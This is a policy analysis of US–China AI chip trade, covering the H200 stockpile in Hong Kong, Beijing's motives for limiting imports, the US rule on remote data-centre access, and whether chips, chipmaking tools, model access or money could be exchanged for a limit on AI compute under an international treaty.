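It is unclear how many chips are waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) puts the number at about 600,000, citing two people familiar with the matter. That does not fit Nvidia's accounts. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that licensed H200s made up less than 1 per cent of the previous quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is less than $5,500 each, while an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars.

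At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, which is closer to the reported deliveries to individual companies. The stockpile could include chips that Nvidia or its suppliers had made for Chinese customers but not yet sold. The figure could also be too high.

### Could the H200 triple China's compute?

If each of the ten approved companies could buy 100,000 chips, China could receive a million H200s. If it imported 750,000 in a year, its AI compute would triple from a starting stock equivalent to 375,000 H200s, but only double from one equivalent to 750,000. The size of the existing stock therefore matters as much as the number of new chips, and nobody has a reliable count of it.

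China's stock of AI chips includes those it makes, those smuggled in and the H20s it bought legally. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. If China had 700,000 H20s, they would add only as much processing power as about 100,000 H200s.

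These numbers add up to 440,000, even on the generous assumption that every Huawei chip and every smuggled chip equals a full H200. Adding 750,000 would multiply that total by about 2.7. But the 440,000 figure leaves out chips bought before the controls tightened, smuggling in other years, other Chinese chipmakers and everything Huawei has made in 2026. Including these would raise the starting point, so a tripling looks closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

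Raw processing power is also an imperfect measure. The H20 is weak at the calculations needed for training but has fast memory, so it runs trained models better than its processing power would suggest. A stock of H20s could serve many users but be of little help in training a large new model.

The total also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent. Data centres in Singapore and Malaysia have leased American chips to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Brookings considers the scale marginal, but the Commerce Department apparently thinks it matters more, because it has written a rule to restrict such leasing.

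### Why would Beijing refuse chips its companies want?

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers. Brookings compares this to how China handled payment cards. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, was still much worse. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and agreed to open the market, but it did not license Mastercard until 2020. By the time Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in 2024, UnionPay had caught up with the foreign networks.

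The restrictions on the H200 may work in the same way. If Alibaba can't buy enough Nvidia chips, it has to buy Chinese ones, and its engineers have to write software that runs well on them. Chinese chipmakers then gain revenue and users. The Daily Upside reported that Beijing decided in May to block an Nvidia gaming chip, which suggests that it was protecting its chip industry as well as objecting to the terms of the H200 deal.

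The comparison with payment cards is imperfect, though, because UnionPay could improve without buying anything that a foreign government had banned. Protection gives Chinese chip factories customers, but they still lack the best lithography machines.

Another reason is distrust of the supplier, and the H20 gave Beijing good grounds for it. Washington allowed the chip, barred it once Chinese companies had used it well, then allowed it again three months later. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, argues that large purchases of the H200 would restore dependence on a platform that Washington has repeatedly shown it is willing to restrict. A company could still profit from a chip it might lose in two years, but the risk is greater for a government that wants a whole industry to build its software around the chip.

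A third explanation is that China has adequate substitutes. DeepSeek made its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Brookings reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely with domestic chips. Huawei is also working on a chip-stacking method that it says will match the performance of TSMC's most advanced planned process by 2031. These examples show that Chinese companies can do serious work without Nvidia, but not that domestic supply is sufficient. If it were, there would be no demand for imports and Beijing would have little reason to restrict them.

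Brookings also suggests that Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. China has plenty of electricity and cheap open-weight models, and its "AI Plus" policy encourages companies to use AI in industry and science. On this view, China can tolerate being a few months behind. But this goal explains Beijing's refusal of the chips less well, because millions of people using AI at work also need a great many chips.

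The small deliveries since July fit protectionism and distrust better than a belief that China no longer needs American chips. Beijing can relieve its biggest companies' worst shortages by admitting about 10,000 chips at a time, while keeping most of the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also links the limited imports to China's pursuit of independence in semiconductors.

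### The companies still want them

Prices are the most direct evidence of demand. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university's procurement result of 21 October 2026 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, more than $60,000. By late October, one seller was asking roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight of the chips. This evidence covers only two cards and one asking price, which may not have led to a sale, but prices would hardly be so high if domestic chips were a full replacement.

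Chinese AI companies have also made an effort to rent American chips abroad. Brookings argues that China has moved on, but accepts that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others would gladly take more American compute, and that a shortage of it keeps their models months behind.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have a further reason to want Nvidia as a supplier. Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and AI, so relying on it for chips would give a rival some power over their costs and plans. They can reduce that risk by designing their own chips, as some are doing, but they then need Chinese factories with the capacity to make them.

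This split matters for anyone who hopes to trade chips for something else, because the companies would gain most from an offer of chips but the government would negotiate the deal. Beijing can impose a chip shortage on the companies for years if it expects Chinese industry to benefit later, just as it made shops put up with a worse card network.

### Refusing the product and asking for the parts

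Reports in August 2025 said that Beijing had told companies not to buy the H20 and that Chinese officials wanted controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) relaxed. These positions are consistent if Beijing cares more about supporting domestic chipmakers than about getting as much compute as possible as soon as possible, because the H20 competes with Huawei's chips and imported HBM is used to make them.

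China's local-content rule for wind turbines reflected a similar preference, as did India's wish in 1989 to own the technology for CFC substitutes.

HBM is an awkward example of a means of production, however, because Huawei would use up each stack in a single product and China would still depend on foreign suppliers for more. Lithography machines would give it much more lasting independence. Beijing may have asked for memory because it was the most urgent bottleneck, or because it thought Washington was more likely to agree. By May 2026 China was apparently no longer asking, so the request is a single piece of evidence from a period when Huawei was especially short of memory.

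A preference for the means of production explains the pattern better than general hostility to American technology does. Beijing has allowed some H200s in, and it wanted foreign memory for Huawei's chips. It seems to resist foreign goods most when they would take a large share of a market that Chinese firms are trying to enter.

Chips also lose value while governments argue about them. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, the chip was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, which left the H200 two generations behind. Because deliveries took a year, the same offer was worth considerably less by the time they began.

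### Washington's rule on data centres abroad

The US Commerce Department moved to restrict chip rentals while Beijing was limiting purchases. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, while large AI models are usually trained on many thousands of chips.

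The rule is also meant to prevent obvious ways of evading that threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among ten linked buildings. The requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later reassigns the chips to a Chinese one. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

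The licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is broader because it applies even when no Chinese customer is involved. Qualifying American companies are exempt there, but the exporter must report the sale. The same rule makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It also formally removes a January 2025 control on trained AI models that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

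Export law was written mainly for goods that cross a border, but a chip in Malaysia does not move when a Chinese engineer rents it. The department therefore controls the sale of the chip according to its later use. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address the problem more directly by explicitly extending export controls to remote use.

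Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China itself, much as it can with weapons sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill would take some control over the H200 and similar chips away from the president, so in any future bargain Beijing would have to consider whether Trump could deliver what he promised.

### A divided administration

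The administration has been easing and restricting China's access to AI chips at the same time. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. A small group within the administration had been drafting limits on remote access since the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*.

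The official announcement hints at the disagreement. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler heads, described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally disclaim authorship of their rules. The wording suggests that the bureau did not want the rule, or that others in the administration no longer trusted the bureau to write one.

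Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who resigned while facing allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but it cannot fully explain the rule, because work on the rule had started months earlier. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* notes that the rule could also help the department answer its critics.

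The US government had sped up licences for chips in China but was restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in Malaysia, a combination that was confusing but familiar to Beijing. A Chinese official who had argued in 2025 that American supply was unreliable would have had plenty of evidence for that view in November 2026.

### Access by pressure

China can also obtain technology by withholding something the United States needs. It refines most of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. Some foreign carmakers soon ran short of the magnets made from these metals.

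Washington retaliated in May with its own restrictions, including on chip-design software. In a deal reached in London in June, China agreed to approve rare-earth exports, and in early July Washington lifted the software ban. The H20's return followed within two weeks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had been part of the deal on magnets.

In a second round that autumn, the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of companies on its trade blacklists, and on 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth rules, which would have covered some goods made outside China. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Trump approved H200 sales to China that December.

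The design software is the clearest success for this approach. Chinese engineers wanted it, American companies resumed sales, and it helps China make its own chips. But China was only regaining access it had until May. The H20 and H200 are weaker evidence because Beijing restricted both chips after Washington allowed them. AsiaOne also attributes the looser H200 rules to months of lobbying by Huang, so rare earths may have had only a modest effect on that decision.

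Pressure of this kind has advantages over a treaty. China did not have to accept a duty in return, let inspectors in or wait for other countries to ratify anything. China got results within months, whereas countries have argued for decades about what donors owe under Article 4.7.

The gains are also easy to reverse. Either government can end a suspension, and each use of the rare-earth threat gives other countries more reason to open their own mines and refineries. The threat also did not prevent Washington from tightening its rules on overseas data centres in November 2026, when American companies still wanted Chinese rare earths.

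### Should the controls be for sale?

Supporters of bargaining with export controls argue that the controls will lose their value as leverage. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, China will no longer want to buy the banned chips, so Washington would do better to get something for relaxing the controls before then. Brookings adds that the controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese suppliers.

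The Trump administration also argued that if Chinese companies relied on good but second-rate Nvidia chips, they would have less reason to develop their own and would always remain a step behind. This strategy works only if the buyer doesn't notice it or has no choice. Beijing appears to have understood it, and Chinese regulators were able to limit purchases of the H200.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took the opposite view. He called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage. He and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the right policy depends on how fast AI improves. If AI is heading towards superintelligence, even a short lead could be decisive, and Washington should tighten controls at every stage of the chip supply chain. A ban achieves much less if progress levels off.

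Brookings accepted that framework in February but supported looser controls because it judged that AI progress had levelled off. AI models have since improved quickly, which undercuts its main premise. Its argument about lost sales does not depend on that premise, but a few billion dollars of revenue is a small gain if the lead in AI is as valuable as Sullivan thinks.

Bargaining can also weaken the controls that remain. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea lose business when their governments restrict sales to China, and they accept this partly because the United States says that security requires it. If the United States then grants exceptions in return for 25 per cent of the sale price, those governments may ask why their companies should keep losing business. And if China wins concessions on chips by restricting rare-earth exports, it has a reason to restrict them again.

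The H200 sales support either side less than one might expect. Sullivan feared that China would rush to buy the chips, but for months it took none and later admitted only small batches. Those who hoped to use the chips as a lure have not gained much either. Washington changed its policy on the H20 twice in about three months through administrative decisions, and a buyer who remembers that will concede little in return for a promise of future deliveries. Beijing would value chips already installed in Chinese data centres more highly, but Washington could no longer use those as leverage.

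## Could a limit on AI compute be exchanged for chips, chipmaking tools or shared models?

Washington could offer China technology in exchange for a compute limit, but the technology would have to be compatible with the limit. Extra chips are compatible with a cap on the size of training runs, but they would break a freeze on the number of chips each country owns. Shared models and money conflict less with a limit, but China needs them less than it needs chips. Researchers have published several plans that reward countries for joining an AI safety agreement, though most are designed for countries much further behind than China.

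### Chips add to what a compute treaty limits

A donated wind farm helps to meet a climate target, but chips sent to China would add to what a compute treaty limits. How serious this conflict is depends on what the treaty counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 10 million advanced AI chips, China has 1 million of the same kind, and the United States offers China another 250,000.

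If the treaty froze the number of chips each country owned, China would exceed its ceiling as soon as the shipment arrived. Negotiators could raise China's ceiling to 1.25 million, but then the world total could grow from 11 million to 11.25 million. To keep the total at 11 million, the United States would have to lower its ceiling to 9.75 million and send chips from its own data centres. China could instead scrap old chips as new ones arrived. The treaty would then have to measure processing power, because swapping 250,000 weak chips for 250,000 strong ones would give China much more compute without changing the count.

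A chip transfer is compatible with a cap on training runs, because the cap restricts what a country does with its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the small calculations that make up AI training. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. By the paper's estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so 1,600 could reach the banned level in the same time. If the chips in the example are H100s, China already has more than 600 times that many. Another 250,000 would let it serve more users or carry out more small runs, but its largest lawful run would stay the same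 size.

The treaty could also limit China's compute relative to America's. If it required the United States to keep at least eight times as many chips as China, China could accept all 250,000 chips, which would bring the ratio from 10 to 1 down to 8 to 1. But a ratio does not limit the total. If the United States doubled its stock to 20 million, China could have 2.5 million, and both would have far more compute than when they signed. A world ceiling of 11 million chips would prevent that growth, but the United States would then have to give up about 220,000 chips for China to reach the permitted ratio.

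### Keeping the extra chips out of large training runs

A training cap is the limit most compatible with a chip transfer, but extra chips would also help China break the cap faster. Scher and colleagues accept that a country with plenty of chips might build a forbidden system before others had time to stop it. The exporter would therefore want to supply chips that can run trained models (inference) but are useless for large-scale training.

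One option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is for inspectors to leave fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but sharply restrict the data flowing in and out of the group. The chips could still send text to users, but they could not exchange the much larger volumes of data that training across many groups requires. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to visit and monitor the site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) similarly suggests that exporters could sell chips with limited networking to countries that cannot buy ordinary ones.

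The other option is a chip designed only for inference. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take at least two years to develop and test, plus more time to mass-produce, and they warn that it may be impossible to secure. A skilled government might use other chips for the training operations that this one can't perform.

Progress in AI could also undo the arrangement. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 took about 1,000 two years later. The treaty would have to lower its cap repeatedly to keep the same abilities out of reach, and China would then face a much tighter limit than the one it had accepted in return for the chips.

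Inference may not stay harmless either. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Chips that China received for running models would then add to the activity the treaty needed to restrict.

### Chips, tools, models or money

| Offer | What China would gain | Could the giver withdraw it? | Effect on the limit | What each side would fear |
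|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | More compute within months | Future deliveries only, unless the chips have a remote lock | Fits a training cap, breaks a freeze on chips | Washington: military use. Beijing: a sudden cut-off and lost sales for Chinese chipmakers |
| Chipmaking tools | A lasting ability to make better chips | Hardly, apart from servicing and spare parts | Adds an uncertain amount of compute each year | Washington: permanent loss of leverage. Beijing: foreign inspectors in its factories |
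| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | More and better Chinese AI chips | Future deliveries only | Adds compute in step with the memory supplied | Washington: a stronger Huawei. Beijing: continued dependence |
| Model weights (a trained model's parameters) | A model it can run and adapt itself | No | Adds no chips, but makes existing ones more useful | Washington: copying and misuse. Beijing: hidden flaws |
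| Remote use of models | Better AI services | Yes, at once | Adds no chips in China | Washington: misuse and imitation. Beijing: surveillance and a cut-off |
| A share of income | Money | Yes, at the next payment | None directly, but money can buy chips | Washington: paying a rival. Beijing: reliance on American politics |

Belfield argues that a seller keeps some influence after delivery because chips go out of date so quickly. He also describes a stronger control, a small processor on each chip that requires regular approval from another party. Without that approval, the chip slows down or stops. This would reassure Washington but make the offer less attractive to Beijing, which already distrusts American supply. Another of his options requires every party's approval before a large training run can start. If American chips had the same requirement, Beijing could block American runs too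 and might find the arrangement easier to accept.

Chipmaking tools are harder to fit into any of the three limits because nobody knows in advance how many chips they will produce. Inspectors could help, since fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. The United States could allow sales of tools only to factories that let inspectors count every AI chip leaving the building. But if China later expelled the inspectors, it would still have the tools.

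High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is easier to match to a limit on AI compute. If each Chinese AI chip needed six stacks of HBM, a supplier that delivered 600,000 stacks a year would let China make 100,000 chips a year. This works only while China makes little HBM itself.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before the treaty, so the United States would keep any lead it had in finished models. Sharing those models would narrow that lead without adding chips. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so an older American model might be little better than their own, and the United States would hesitate to share its latest.

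Under the draft treaty, a country could also retrain an existing model using up to 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with the weights could therefore adapt the model, perhaps by removing its safeguards.

Money conflicts least with a compute limit, but lack of money isn't what stops Chinese companies from buying American chips. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses O'Keefe and colleagues' idea of a "Windfall Trust", which would receive part of the returns from advanced AI on behalf of all living people. If such a trust paid out $100 billion equally, people in China would receive about $17 billion, enough to buy more than 500,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Even a cash payment could therefore work against the limit if China could spend it on hardware.

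### Both countries are closing off their best models

China might also restrict access to its own models. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes a Reuters report from 7 July that regulators had met large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered open-weight models as well as those that companies keep private. Tan does not report a decision.

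Beijing also gave itself stronger powers on 1 July to block transfers of sensitive technology and undo completed deals. It had already ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese founders.

Washington had been the first to restrict access to models. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. It later eased the restrictions on Fable, but in July only selected American organisations could use Mythos. Tan reports that Beijing was watching closely because it feared such models could find weaknesses in Chinese software.

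These restrictions could make Chinese models more useful in a negotiation. China would gain little by offering access to models that anyone can download. If it kept its best models within China, it could offer to share them in return for access to American ones. The swap would be most useful for narrow purposes such as finding software flaws, where each government wants to know what the other's models can do. It would not ease China's hardware shortage.

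### Membership as the price of chips

Belfield has the most detailed plan for giving countries access to chips in return for following safety rules. He calls it a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not follow international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety rules and check compliance. Countries in the agreement would export large numbers of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that complied. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

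The suppliers would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording its owner. They would then trace sales through the supply chain with random audits, add security features to the chips and finally refuse sales to countries outside the agency. Belfield thinks a few supplier countries could run the scheme because the companies that dominate each stage of production are based there.

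Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. He still argued in 2024 that his agreement would treat China better than the controls then in place, because it offered a way back to advanced chips. That argument is weaker now that Washington allows H200 sales to China without asking Beijing to accept any safety rules, since membership is a reward only if it provides something a country cannot get by staying out. The agreement would also let China buy chips without guaranteeing a quantity.

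Earlier proposals have a similar structure but less detail. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a "club approach" in which a country would have to join a system of compute oversight to get cutting-edge chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would share safe AI technology with countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a broad moratorium combined with a joint research project. Countries could join the moratorium and share the economic benefits without seeing the research.

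*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft article under which countries would collaborate "in good-faith" to distribute the benefits of safe AI worldwide. The article does not name an amount or a date, so a country that received nothing would have as much trouble proving a breach as developing countries have had under the climate convention.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI resources could attract states "not at the forefront of AI development". A country with few data centres might well accept a compute limit in return for good models and some cloud computing. The same offer would be worth much less to China, which already has both.

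### Treaties that slow the leader

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China is a founder, and China and the United States are the only initial members of the executive council that would govern the agreement. Both would have to approve its decisions and pay towards its budget. The proposed inducements, "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", are for other countries, with economic sanctions as a possible backup.

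Article I of the draft denies countries that do not join the AI chips and chipmaking capacity that could lead to superintelligence. If China joined, it would qualify for this hardware, but the article does not oblige anyone to sell it.

The cap could be worth more to China than any shipment of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed maximum, so Chinese companies can already train up to the limit. American companies could no longer use their larger stock of chips to train bigger models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as one of the drawbacks. The United States would keep its finished models and have more chips to run them on, but the two countries would be much closer to equal in training new ones.

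Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States might both accept a limit and pay China. In it, an American company works with the government to build an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and Beijing fears that the system will rapidly design much stronger successors. China threatens war unless development stops.

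The two governments avoid war through a mostly one-sided agreement. China can verify that American AI development is moving slowly, while the United States verifies little in China because China has few chips. The agreement might also give China the previous generation of American models or a direct share of American economic growth.

In this scenario the leading country both takes on the duty and provides the help, while China contributes by not attacking. Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible future, not a prediction, and leave benefit sharing outside their study. They therefore do not estimate how large a payment would satisfy Beijing or explain how China could enforce it once the American system became more powerful.

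### Selling chips while keeping a lead

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes guiding American export policy by the ratio of American to Chinese total compute. It estimates this ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggests aiming for about 8 or 9 to 1, which would leave room for substantial sales. The current cap on H200 sales could let China buy as many as 2 million chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

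The plan would also limit American companies to selling chips about as good as those that China makes in large numbers. The H200 would not qualify because it has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip.

This policy requires nothing of Beijing, so it is not yet an exchange. It would become one only if China agreed to the ceiling that Washington now proposes to enforce through its own sales. Beijing would have two reasons to object. Accepting the ceiling would mean agreeing to stay behind, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. The chips on offer would also be close substitutes for Huawei's, and Beijing has resisted that kind of import most.

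Washington would struggle to measure the ratio too. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the Trump administration's figure. An error as large as the gap between those estimates, about 600,000 chips, would be more than twice the 250,000 additional chips that the 8-to-1 ratio in the earlier example allowed in China.

### Could sharing technology speed up the race?

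In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide what countries could share into the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. They argue that access to these benefits could depend on following safety rules, much as President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

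Sharing the gains from AI might also calm a race, because a country that expects a good share loses less if another country gets there first. But in some economic models of competition, sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect, because it gives the country that is behind a better chance of winning.

A gift of technology can give a country a reason to race by raising its chance of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the country and racing costs it 15. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, it loses 5 on average by racing. If the gift raises that chance to 30 per cent, it gains 15 on average. A gift of money would not have this effect unless the country spent it on AI. China is already competing, so its decision is how hard to race. The argument still favours offering remote access to models over chips or tools, because the supplier can switch it off if the recipient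 starts to race.

Dennis and colleagues consider US competitors such as China only briefly. They suggest that a United States with a dominant lead might share some benefits with competitors, under tight conditions, to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. They expect sharing with competitors to be harder than sharing with poorer countries, for both political and security reasons.

### What the payments should reward

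Carbon credits gave factories a reason to produce more HFC-23, the waste gas they were paid to destroy. Paying China for each chip it did not acquire would create a similar problem. Suppose China were forecast to own 2 million chips, and Washington paid it $10,000 for each chip below that number. If China had planned to own only 1.5 million, it would receive $5 billion without changing its plans. It would also have a reason to order more chips before the talks to raise the forecast.

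A ratio creates the opposite temptation, to hide chips, because the fewer China appears to have, the more it can import. Negotiators can avoid both problems by setting a fixed ceiling, based on a date before the talks began, and offering a fixed reward for staying under it. China might still hide chips to stay under the ceiling, so inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centres as well as visit declared ones.

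China would also need a way to report that promised help had not come. The ozone treaty had a procedure for this, but the climate convention does not. The procedure could be simpler in an AI agreement, because inspectors can count chips, while governments can dispute whether climate finance is "adequate". For example, China might give notice that 50,000 chips due in April had not arrived. A technical body would check the delivery records within 30 days, and China would keep to the training cap while it waited.

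Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto a decision by the treaty's technical body, so Washington could block a finding that it had failed to deliver. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing in advance on an automatic consequence for non-delivery. They would also have to define delivery. Chinese officials have kept American chips out after Washington approved them, so an agreement should treat chips offered at the border as delivered.

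### Who should deliver first?

If Washington sent all 250,000 chips at the start, Beijing could install them and then expel the inspectors. If Beijing went first, it would have to stop large training runs and reveal where its chips were, and Washington could then refuse to ship anything. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries that plan around promised benefits can become more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them.

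Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce both risks. The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, and then requires an updated register at least every 90 days. Deliveries could follow the same schedule, with China receiving 50,000 chips once inspectors had confirmed its first register and another 50,000 after each of the next four updates. If either side backed out after three deliveries, China would have 150,000 chips and the United States would have kept the other 100,000.

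The risks would still be uneven, because Washington could stop the shipments and would still know where China's data centres are. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could report their approximate location remotely, which would reveal less than a visit. This would require new or modified chips that are very hard to tamper with, so it could not replace inspections at the start.

Another problem is that China has less to lose by breaking the agreement after the last delivery. Because chips have a short useful life, Washington could promise regular replacements as long as China complied, and inspectors could certify that an old chip was destroyed for each new one. The draft treaty already provides for supervised destruction. These swaps would keep China's compute under a fixed ceiling and give it a reason to stay in the agreement, at least until its own chips were as good.

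The United States would probably want to start with remote access to models, which it can switch off, then send chips in instalments, and supply chipmaking tools only after China had complied for several years. China would prefer to get the tools early because they would protect it if the United States later backed out. A possible compromise is to supply HBM first and allow tools to be sold in stages to inspected factories, though American officials could still decide that any risk of losing control of the tools was too great.

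The penalty should depend on the breach. A late or missed delivery might justify extra chips or a delay in the next inspection, while a large illegal training run would justify ending all deliveries because it can't be undone. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a secret project that ran for that long could change who was ahead.

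### Objections to paying with technology

If unchecked AI could kill everyone, Beijing has its own reason to stop, so an American critic might ask why Washington should offer anything in return for a limit. Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach agreement largely because they share this fear, which suggests that the compensation could be small. Compensation might still help two governments that both see the danger settle who should give up more, even if it could not persuade a government that saw none.

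The objection about military use is harder to answer. AI Frontiers warns that large numbers of second-rate chips could power weapons, intelligence analysis and industrial robots, none of which requires a record-breaking training run. Inspectors might confirm that a data centre was not training a large model but still not learn whom it served. Supporters of an exchange can reply that China will make or smuggle some chips anyway, and that inspected chips are less worrying than hidden ones. That reply is persuasive only if the agreement also brings existing Chinese chips under inspection.

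Another objection is that a government will not give up something it considers vital in exchange for technology. Charlie Andrade's China Focus essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) applies political scientist William Norris's three tests for economic pressure. The target must need the trade more than the other side does, it must have no easy substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls failed all three tests in China.

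An offer of chips might also fail if Chinese substitutes improve and Beijing sees a compute limit as a threat to its security. Andrade is more hopeful about cooperation on dangers that both countries face, and suggests starting with modest measures such as a channel for reporting incidents and shared tests for dangerous abilities. Technology could make a larger agreement less burdensome for China, but it probably could not replace a shared belief that the limit was necessary.
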